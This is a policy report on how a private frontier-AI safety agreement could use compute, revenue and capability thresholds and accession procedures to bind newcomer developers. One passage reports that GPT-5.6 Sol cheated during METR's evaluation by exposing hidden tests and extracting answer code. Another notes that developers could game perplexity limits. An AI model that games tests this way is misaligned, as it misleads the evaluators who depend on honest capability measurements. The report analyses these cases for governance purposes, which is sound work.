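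A revenue test works badly for newcomers that raise money long before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product, so its revenue would not have indicated what it could build. A revenue test also takes effect late. A newcomer that first earns more than $500 million in 2027 would not count as a large developer under California law until January 2028.

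Research spending is a better signal, because companies have to spend the money before they have the model. But companies and their accountants have some choice about what to call research. A young developer may also receive computing power instead of buying it. Much of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI, for instance, came as cloud credits. A spending test should therefore count donated or discounted computing at its market price. Even then, it would miss a company that reached the frontier without spending much, and a compute threshold is most likely to miss the same kind of company.

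Size thresholds also go out of date. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. By June 2026, it was proposing a revenue threshold of $500 million.

An agreement can set different thresholds for different obligations. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum commentary on a federal draft, notes that the draft's whistleblower protections cover the whole industry, while its audits apply only to large developers. Signatories could likewise ask little of small companies at first, which would make it easier for those companies to join early.

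### The October 2026 dispute over 10²⁵

The choice of compute threshold became a political dispute in the autumn of 2026. On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI safety. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill represented the proposals in its June framework. On 17 October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. His post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

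Sacks had taken a similar position a month earlier. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, and that outside evaluators should not police competitors that have not reached it. EconoTimes reports that on 30 November he said a 10²⁵ threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller developers, helping the richer laboratories.

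On compute alone, he is largely right. A company with 10,000 chips crosses 10²⁵ in about a month, and Kumar and Manning expected 77 models to have crossed it by the end of 2026. But the June framework also requires companies to meet a test of AI revenue or research spending, and few start-ups are large enough to do so. If the bill kept that test, it would cover far fewer companies than Sacks feared. The spokesperson's statement suggests that it did, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the test to the framework rather than to the bill.

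The "eventually" in his objection is harder to answer. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, but the AI industry is growing much faster than prices, so more companies will pass it every year. To address this, the framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least annually. A private agreement would need a similar procedure, and the established developers would probably control it.

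Sacks and Anthropic also want thresholds for different purposes. Sacks wants to identify which companies are at the frontier. Anthropic says it based its thresholds on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, and warns that this amount may fall. If it does, a threshold that rises with the leading models would move in the wrong direction, and Anthropic suggests that capability thresholds may eventually make more sense.

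Anthropic's public response dealt with complaints other than the compute line. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 October the company said it would revise the draft, after safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, then listed what he saw as the four main criticisms: the bill's effect on state laws, the conditions for blocking a model, the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the company had learned enough from the summer's incidents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the statement and attacks it for conceding too little to the safety side.

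A bill can have a lower compute threshold than another and still be weaker. The FRONTIER Act, which is before the House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher than that of Anthropic's draft framework. Yet Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Signatories to a private agreement can use this by setting a lower threshold with lighter duties. They might require an early joiner to notify the others when it trains a model past 10²⁵ FLOP, and to observe the 60-day waiting period only for models above 10²⁶. If the newcomer with 10,000 chips trained a single model continuously, it would have to notify the others after about a month, giving them roughly ten months' warning before the waiting period could apply.

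## Capability thresholds

A capability threshold brings a developer into an agreement based on what its model can do, regardless of how much compute went into training it. Such a threshold could have covered DeepSeek's R1, which would have fallen below a compute threshold at the EU's level. But someone has to test the model, and a developer can dispute a test result more easily than a chip count.

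Suppose the three developers with the 60-day waiting period want to write a capability threshold. They start with the capability that worries them most, which for a pacing agreement is probably the ability to do AI research with little human help. They choose a test as a proxy for it, such as a set of long programming tasks, and decide who will run it. This could be the developer itself, a rival or an independent evaluator. Then they set a score and decide what happens when a model reaches it. If the model's developer has signed the agreement, the 60-day wait would begin. If it has not, a high score could only change the signatories' own duties or prompt them to invite the company to join.

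The test may be a poor measure of the capability. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Which models a tester can reach

Anyone can test a model whose weights the developer has published. Testers can run it on their own machines, repeat the test as often as they like, and train away its refusals to find out what it can do without them.

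Testers can buy access to a commercial model, but only to the version that customers get. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack will do badly on a test of cyberattacks, even if it could do well without its safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version alongside the final one and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. A rival's evaluator could not count on getting either kind of access. Developers also withdraw old models. After METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

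Outsiders can test a model that a company keeps for itself only if the company consents. Anthropic consented to a visit by METR from 12 August to 29 October 2026 that included results from unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

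Unreleased models have changed the evidence on how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. A newcomer that used its best model only for its own research could therefore pass a capability threshold without any signatory knowing.

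### Ten points below the best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale, so models released years apart can be compared. Signatories could use it to set a relative threshold that covers any developer with a model within 10 points of the best. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gave that model 167, which would put the threshold at 157. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have since taken the top places, so the threshold would now be higher. The table compares some older models with 157. Its scores come from two editions of Epoch AI's data, which can differ by a fraction of a point.

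| Model | Released | Score | Confidence interval | Within 10 points of GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.3 | 141.7–150.5 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | No, but the interval reaches the line |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 | No, but the interval reaches the line |

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly meet the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls two points short, but Google's new Gemini 4 Argon probably qualifies. For companies without a listed score, it helps to convert points into months of progress. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 in Epoch's own estimate, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At those rates, 10 points represent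 7.3 to 8.6 months of progress.

A newcomer is therefore covered if its best model matches what the leader had seven to nine months ago. If Chinese developers trail by six to seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, the best of them would meet the threshold by half a point to three points. If they could no longer follow the leaders' work closely and fell thirteen to fourteen months behind, they would trail by 15 to 19 points and fall well short of the threshold.

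Those margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than 10 points wide, which is wider than the band the clause covers. The agreement has to specify whether the clause applies to the central estimate or the top of the interval. Using the top would include Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A band measured in points also represents less time when progress speeds up. Epoch found that the best score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, so 10 points would have represented about 16 months at the earlier pace. Signatories that want a steady amount of warning could define the band in months instead, and cover any developer whose best model matches the best model from nine months earlier.

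### A 24-hour line and GPT-5.6 Sol

An absolute threshold stays the same when the leading developers improve their models. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks. An agreement could, for example, cover any model with a horizon of at least 24 hours at a 50% success rate.

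METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard capability thresholds are to apply. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In some tasks the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

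| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the other leading models. The standard rule supports this conclusion because it places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than 16 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, the latest rate given in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

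The signatories would have to choose how to score cheating before they knew whom the rule favoured. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats a lot scores lower, so its developer stays outside the agreement for longer, even though the cheating is itself a safety concern. If it counts as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do. A better rule might treat a high rate of cheating as crossing the threshold until the tester can get a result that cheating doesn't distort. Developers could still dispute the rate, because METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

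Capability estimates can be unreliable even when a model isn't hiding its abilities. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026 METR also considered correcting errors in its estimates of how long the tasks take people. The correction might cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. A 30% cut would lower a model's horizon from 30 hours to 21. If the threshold lay between those figures, the developer would fall outside the agreement even though the model had not changed. The clause therefore has to name the edition of the test and the method of calculation.

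METR has since extended its tests to longer tasks. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues with a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If so, the leaders have passed the 24-hour threshold, and a newcomer seven to nine months behind them would pass it early in 2027. Like a fixed compute threshold, it would soon cover companies well behind the frontier.

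The kind of task matters as much as the scoring. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with records of real research work inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that models can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Records of real work may better show whether AI is speeding up research, but only the companies hold them, so signatories could not use them to measure an outsider.

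### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a capability measure that applies earlier in development. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

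A capability threshold based on pretraining loss could be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new pace, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

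Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. A METR employee makes this point in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But perplexity would need a good deal of work before several companies could use it as a shared threshold. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Davidmanheim (2026) therefore objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a naive comparison would place Anthropic much closer to any limit. Measuring per character would remove that distortion. Pachocki himself points out that developers use different test data, and that perplexity misses the large gains from teaching a model to reason step by step.

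Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create shared test data. They worry more about developers gaming the perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, and auditors might miss subtler tricks. They still support the proposal as a standard the industry could improve, but note that Pachocki does not name anyone to judge compliance.

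The limit would also be hard to apply to newcomers. Testers need the model as it was before its developer trained it to be an assistant, and companies rarely sell access to that version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other developers.

### The developers' own danger levels

Many developers already have their own thresholds, which an agreement could borrow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process without human help.

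Anthropic calls its levels for the same danger CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 likewise concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns better-resourced groups and new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

The lower levels are similar enough that lawyers could merge them, but the upper ones differ. A model that could make a known agent without human help might be Critical for OpenAI and still fall short of CB-2. The CB levels also have no equivalent to OpenAI's cybersecurity levels, under which both GPT-6.2 models are Critical. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rates both models High in biology and chemistry but rates only Astra High in self-improvement.

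Agreeing on the wording of a threshold would not lead companies to the same judgements while each assesses its own models. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. That may be right, but another company could interpret the same wording and results differently. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic already appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy on AI research.

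Self-assessment still has some value, because a company that admits to a high level takes on burdens. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, a first for a model it released to the public. Under an agreement, such an admission could trigger duties at once, and a shared evaluator could trigger them even if the company disagreed. The agreement itself would define the levels, so that no company could loosen the definitions alone and a newcomer without a framework would have one to use.

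The evaluator would need stronger rights to publish than METR had in June, when it tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Signatories could give their evaluator an unconditional right to publish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Publishing that one fact would reveal few trade secrets.

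### Compute first, then tests

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger than a compute threshold, but it applies later, because testers need a finished model. Testing can also be expensive. METR studied whether models could speed up the training of a small language model and allowed up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A hundred such runs would cost up to $1 million, while a newcomer might pay about $16 million to rent chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A large developer could easily afford the testing, but a small firm that adjusts open models could not.

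An agreement can combine the two thresholds by using compute to determine who must take the test and the test result to determine who has further duties. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using compute as a first filter in a 2024 paper on regulation. In the running example, a signatory whose model passed 10²⁵ FLOP would have to give the evaluator access within 30 days. If the model scored above the capability line, the 60-day wait would begin. If it scored below, the developer would have no further duties until the next test, perhaps after six months or a tripling of training compute, since further training can make a weak model strong.

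The compute filter can be low because it triggers only a duty to test, and a developer whose model did poorly on the test would lose only some time and money. Even a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would miss models like DeepSeek's R1, so a second route into testing would help. For instance, testing could also cover any published model within 10 points of the best on Epoch's index, regardless of its training compute.

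Outsiders that keep their models private remain the hardest case, because signatories can estimate their compute but cannot test their models. Signatories could borrow an approach from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities but lets the developer argue that it does not pose systemic risk. When deciding whether to relax their own duties, signatories could presume that an outsider above the compute threshold has also crossed the capability threshold, unless it lets the evaluator test its model. This would give newcomers some reason to allow testing, unless they want the signatories to relax their limits.

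## How newcomers join: accession procedures

A threshold can identify a newcomer, but the newcomer has no obligations until it signs. Accession is the procedure for joining an existing agreement. The founders have to decide who may apply, what an applicant must show, who judges the application, which text the applicant accepts, when its duties begin, and how later changes to the text will apply to it. Governments have long used accession for treaties, and banks have developed a faster method for their contracts.

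Given the 60-day waiting period, a simple test of any accession procedure is whether it would get the fourth company to sign before that company finishes its model in January 2028.

### Who may apply

Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention, a state can accede to a treaty if the treaty allows it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed to allow it, or if all the parties agree later. If the founders do not provide for accession, any one of them can therefore keep an applicant out. Similarly, nobody can join a contract without the consent of the existing parties, who can give it in advance.

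Any member of the United Nations can accede to the Convention by depositing a document with the Secretary-General. No vote is held, and the Convention takes effect for that state 30 days later. The founders of a safety agreement could likewise let any company that trains general-purpose models join by sending in a signed copy.

Some AI pledges already let newcomers join. On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. According to the text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state or company can manage all the risks alone.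 The call remains open to new endorsements, but Google and Meta have not signed.

Independent experts wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with the AI Act, and the EU published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, any current or potential provider of a general-purpose model can sign at any time by emailing a form. The form needs only the signature of someone senior enough to bind the company.

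By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Many are far from the frontier, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb and the business software company ServiceNow. Of the nine leading developers compared earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed one chapter. Meta and the four Chinese developers are not on the list. Open accession has made it easy for small companies to join but has not persuaded the large ones that wanted to stay out.

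The small signatories are still useful because one of them may grow into a newcomer. But the code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and other providers need not sign it. A company that signed the code while small may therefore not have accepted the rules that matter most once it grows. A private agreement could avoid this gap by having every applicant sign all the terms at the start, including those that do not yet apply to it.

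The code also has state backing. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other providers have to show compliance in some other way and may face more requests for information. Companies that set up a private agreement cannot offer this advantage.

### What an applicant must show

Open accession lets a company join for the reputation and do little. If signatories vote on the rules or share sensitive findings, they will also want to know whom they are admitting. Signatories can ask applicants to qualify first.

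The Antarctic Treaty separates joining from voting. Twelve states signed it in 1959, and any UN member may accede. An acceding state takes on the treaty's duties, including a ban on military bases. Under Article IX, however, it may take part in the meetings that govern the continent only while it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. The founders keep their seats at these meetings whether or not they do research. Seventeen later states have earned seats, and about half of the parties have none. The states with seats decide by consensus whether an applicant's research is enough, and they have repeatedly failed to agree on Canada's request.

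The useful part for a safety agreement is that duties come before influence. A start-up could accept the rules and learn how the signatories apply them years before it had a vote. But the signatories should not copy the test of activity too closely. Several states have built research stations close together on King George Island, one of the easier parts of Antarctica to reach, and critics suspect that some of them did so more to gain a seat than to do research. If a developer earned its vote by training a frontier model, the agreement would reward the activity that a pacing agreement tries to slow.

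The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, asks for more before it admits anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets three criteria:

- **Capability.** The applicant must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish guidelines for managing them. It must also show that it supports safety research and reviews its models throughout their life, in a way that can delay or suspend a release.
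- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

The capability criterion depends on what counts as a frontier model. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The threshold therefore lags the frontier by a year. Since mid-November 2026, for example, a model has had to beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At the pace of progress on Epoch's index, a company could be about 14 to 16 points behind the leader and still qualify. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more companies that could contribute.

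Suppose the fourth company had applied when it was founded in 2026. It could have published safety guidelines within weeks and promised three years of fees, but it had no models, so it could not have shown how it reviews them throughout their life. By late 2027 it would have had chips, staff and a training run under way. The criterion mentions expertise and resources rather than a finished model, so an unusually rich start-up might persuade the members at this point. Most start-ups would have to wait until they had finished a model. For the fourth company, that would be January 2028, when it could already be using the model to build the next one.

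The Forum's criteria therefore select established companies and do little to bring in new entrants early. Amazon and Meta were already among the world's largest technology companies when they joined in 2024. The Forum had the same six members in June 2025, and they did not include xAI, which was announced in the month the Forum was founded.

These criteria make sense for the Forum's own work. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information, including about weaknesses in their models, and would not want to share it with a company they knew nothing about. The safety criterion may also improve a company's conduct before it joins, since applicants have to publish guidelines first. But an agreement meant to bind newcomers would need an earlier stage of membership with lighter requirements.

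A new body may soon face the same choice. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms, and that nobody has yet set out the new body's enforcement powers.

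FINRA covers new brokerage firms very well because federal law requires almost every firm that deals with the public to join. A new firm must apply before it opens for business, and FINRA checks it against 14 standards and normally decides within 180 days. Without a similar law, an AI developer could decline to apply and continue training.

The plans for the new authority do not solve this problem. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of a report by The Information, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but the authority's standards could apply to them once their models reach a capability threshold. The authority would set that threshold, and the companies have not decided how membership will work. If Meta never joins, the standards will not bind it even if its models reach the threshold. Some people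 in the industry also fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and keep developers of open models from helping to write the standards.

### Negotiated, standard and partial terms

After the signatories have accepted an applicant, they can bargain with it over the terms or hand it a text to sign.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiates terms with each applicant. Article XII of its founding agreement lets a state or a self-governing customs territory join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". Two-thirds of members must approve those terms, though in practice members seek consensus. The applicant describes its trade laws to a working party that any member can join, then negotiates tariffs separately with each member that asks. The best terms it grants to any member apply to all members.

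Joining the WTO takes a long time. Kyrgyzstan was the quickest, taking two years and ten months. China took 15 years, counting from its application to the WTO's predecessor, and Russia took 19. Each member can use the process to settle other disputes. Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia in 2008, held up Russian membership until the two countries agreed in 2011 on how to monitor trade across their disputed border.

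Latecomers also accepted stricter terms than the founders had. Most founding members remain free to tax their exports, but China had to give up export taxes on everything except 84 listed products. When it restricted exports of industrial raw materials, other members brought a case and won. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges held that China could not justify its export taxes under the general exceptions for conservation and health, because its terms of accession did not make those exceptions available. China also capped its tariffs at about 10% on average, compared with about 50% for India, a founder.

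AI companies would need to negotiate faster than this. xAI released a model roughly competitive with the leaders' in February 2025, 19 months after Musk announced the company, which is less time than even Kyrgyzstan's talks took. A fast newcomer would also have more bargaining power than these states did. States accepted hard terms because they wanted access to the members' markets, but a fast newcomer has little to gain from joining a pacing agreement. It might demand concessions from the signatories, who might grant them to preserve their own limit.

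Banks handle the same problem with a standard text. Two firms that trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) usually sign a master agreement published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). When the rules have to change for everyone, ISDA publishes a protocol. A firm joins by sending ISDA a standard letter, to which it may not add conditions. The letter amends the firm's existing agreements with every other firm that has sent one. Firms can join this way for as long as the protocol stays open.

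In 2020, for example, ISDA published a protocol for amending existing contracts to replace LIBOR, a reference interest rate that was about to disappear. More than 10,000 firms and funds joined. A bank with 500 clients could join by sending one letter instead of negotiating 500 amendments.

ISDA protocols are the best private precedent for automatic coverage, because a firm that joins by letter agrees in advance that the terms will apply between it and firms that join later. An AI safety agreement could use the same kind of letter. But firms that trade derivatives already have contracts with each other and need to keep them consistent. A company joining an AI safety agreement may have no contract with the existing signatories, so its letter would create new duties between them.

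An easy procedure also cannot make unpopular terms attractive. In 2014, 18 large banks joined a protocol that delayed their right to cancel trades when another bank was failing. Many investment funds refused to give up that right. In 2017, American regulators required the largest banks to put the delay into their contracts, which left clients that wanted to trade with those banks little choice but to accept it.

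Partial acceptance is a middle option between negotiating the terms and accepting a fixed text. A state can join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular provision. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention permits this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 21, a reservation works in both directions, so if a state reserves against a duty to share information, the other parties need not share that information with it either.

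This exchange makes sense when two parties owe each other a duty, but it does not work for a waiting period. If the fourth company joined with a reservation against the 60 days, the signatories could not drop the wait only in relation to the newcomer, because each company either waits or does not. Article 20 has a stricter rule for such cases. If a treaty has few negotiating states and its full application among all parties is essential to each one's consent, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. Treaties can also prohibit reservations, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does.

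The EU code lets companies sign individual chapters. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that xAI agreed only to the safety and security chapter. It left out transparency and copyright, whose rules it considered harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), so it has to show in other ways that it meets the law on those two subjects. Partial signing helped safety here because a company that disliked the copyright rules still accepted the safety rules. A safety agreement could likewise put testing, outside evaluators and the waiting period in separate chapters. But the newcomers that worry the signatories most would probably leave out the waiting period, so the founders should make that chapter compulsory for any company above the threshold.

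### When duties begin and how amendments arrive

A treaty normally binds a latecomer from the day its consent takes effect and does not apply to earlier conduct. If a private agreement followed that rule, its waiting period would not cover a model that a new signatory was already using. Suppose the fourth company finishes its model on 10 January 2028, starts using it that day and signs on 1 February. The waiting period would first apply to its next model, perhaps a year later. The founders could require a new signatory to stop using any model it finished within the past 60 days until 60 days after its completion. The company would then have to stop until 10 March. It could avoid this by not signing until then, so the clause works best alongside some reward for joining early.

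The Commission accepts that new signatories to the EU code may need time for measures such as better cybersecurity, and it will treat them as acting in good faith in the meantime. The Montreal Protocol is stricter. Under Article 17, a state that joins late must immediately meet the obligations that apply to the founders on that date, even though the founders reached them in stages. A safety agreement could give newcomers time to install security measures, which takes months, but hold them immediately to the waiting period, which a company can observe from the first day.

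Amendments are harder to extend to every party than the original text. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind existing parties that reject it, while a state that joins afterwards normally joins the amended treaty. Two versions can then be in force at once, and the newcomer may owe the newer duties to some parties and the older ones to others. The EU code has a similar weakness. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises the code, reviews it at least every two years, and signatories can decline an updated text or withdraw at any time. Accexible was on the Commission's list of signatories in April 2026 but was no longer on it in September.

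Other treaties put more pressure on parties to accept changes. The states with seats under the Antarctic Treaty can amend it by unanimous agreement, and any other party that has not ratified the change two years after it takes effect counts as having withdrawn. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote of the parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the protocol already covers, if majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries agree. The change binds all parties after six months, including those that voted against it.

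AI thresholds go out of date quickly, and if every change needed fresh signatures, companies would soon be bound by different versions of the agreement. A newcomer's letter should therefore accept the amendment procedure along with the text. The newcomer then risks being outvoted by established rivals, who could write rules that suit themselves. A right to leave before an amendment takes effect would limit that risk, but it would also let a company leave to avoid a stricter rule.

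### One contract with a shared auditor

A newcomer can also join without contracting with its rivals. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which one developer's failed test leads the others to pause similar work. The versions differ in who does the checking, and so in what a newcomer would have to sign.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the others | Who decides when work resumes | What a newcomer signs |
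|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Developers publish results | Each developer | Nothing |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The developers together | A contract with all the others |
| Mutual auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | One contract with the auditor |
| Pausing required by law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | Nothing, because the law applies |

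Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, partly because a single developer that doesn't take part might cause severe harm. The second version adds contractual penalties, with an independent arbitrator for disputes, but a developer could still choose to pay the penalty and carry on. In a variation on this version, the Frontier Model Forum would pass on the warnings and make pausing a condition of membership. Alaga and Schuett recommended that the Forum adopt such a rule. The Forum's published criteria require members to have reviews that can delay their own models, but not to stop when another member's model fails.

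Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing, but they consider the mutual auditor especially promising in the meantime. Each developer makes the same promises in a contract with the same auditor. Each developer promises to let the auditor test all its frontier models, to pause if one fails, and to let the auditor warn the other developers. It also promises to pause work on similar models if the auditor reports a failure at another developer, and to resume only when the auditor agrees.

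If the three developers in the example had set up their agreement this way, the fourth company could join by signing the same contract. It would not have to negotiate with its rivals, and they would not have to sign anything new if their contracts already covered later signatories. If each existing contract permits the auditor to warn "the other two developers", the auditor needs the existing developers' permission to warn a fourth. The contracts should therefore refer to every developer that has signed the standard text. They should also oblige the auditor to accept any developer that meets the published conditions, so that an existing client cannot press it to turn a competitor away.

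A legal drawback of the single contract is that the fourth company would make its promises to the auditor, so its rivals could not normally sue over a breach unless the standard text gave them that right.

A young developer would give up little by signing such a contract, which makes early signing attractive. The scheme covers only frontier models, and a warning about a leading model would stop work only on similar models, so a company well behind the leaders could carry on. However, Alaga and Schuett note that developers who are behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up, particularly if each developer can choose its own auditor. A leader might also raise a false alarm to slow the companies behind it. A shared auditor with one set of tests makes both kinds of abuse harder, but the number of companies a pause stops would still depend on the definition of a "similar" model, which Alaga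 and Schuett leave open.

Developers may not want to give one organisation that much power. A pause could cost them billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett expect them to take part only if they trust the auditor and if their main competitors also join. A newcomer may find it even harder to trust an auditor that its established rivals chose and helped to pay.

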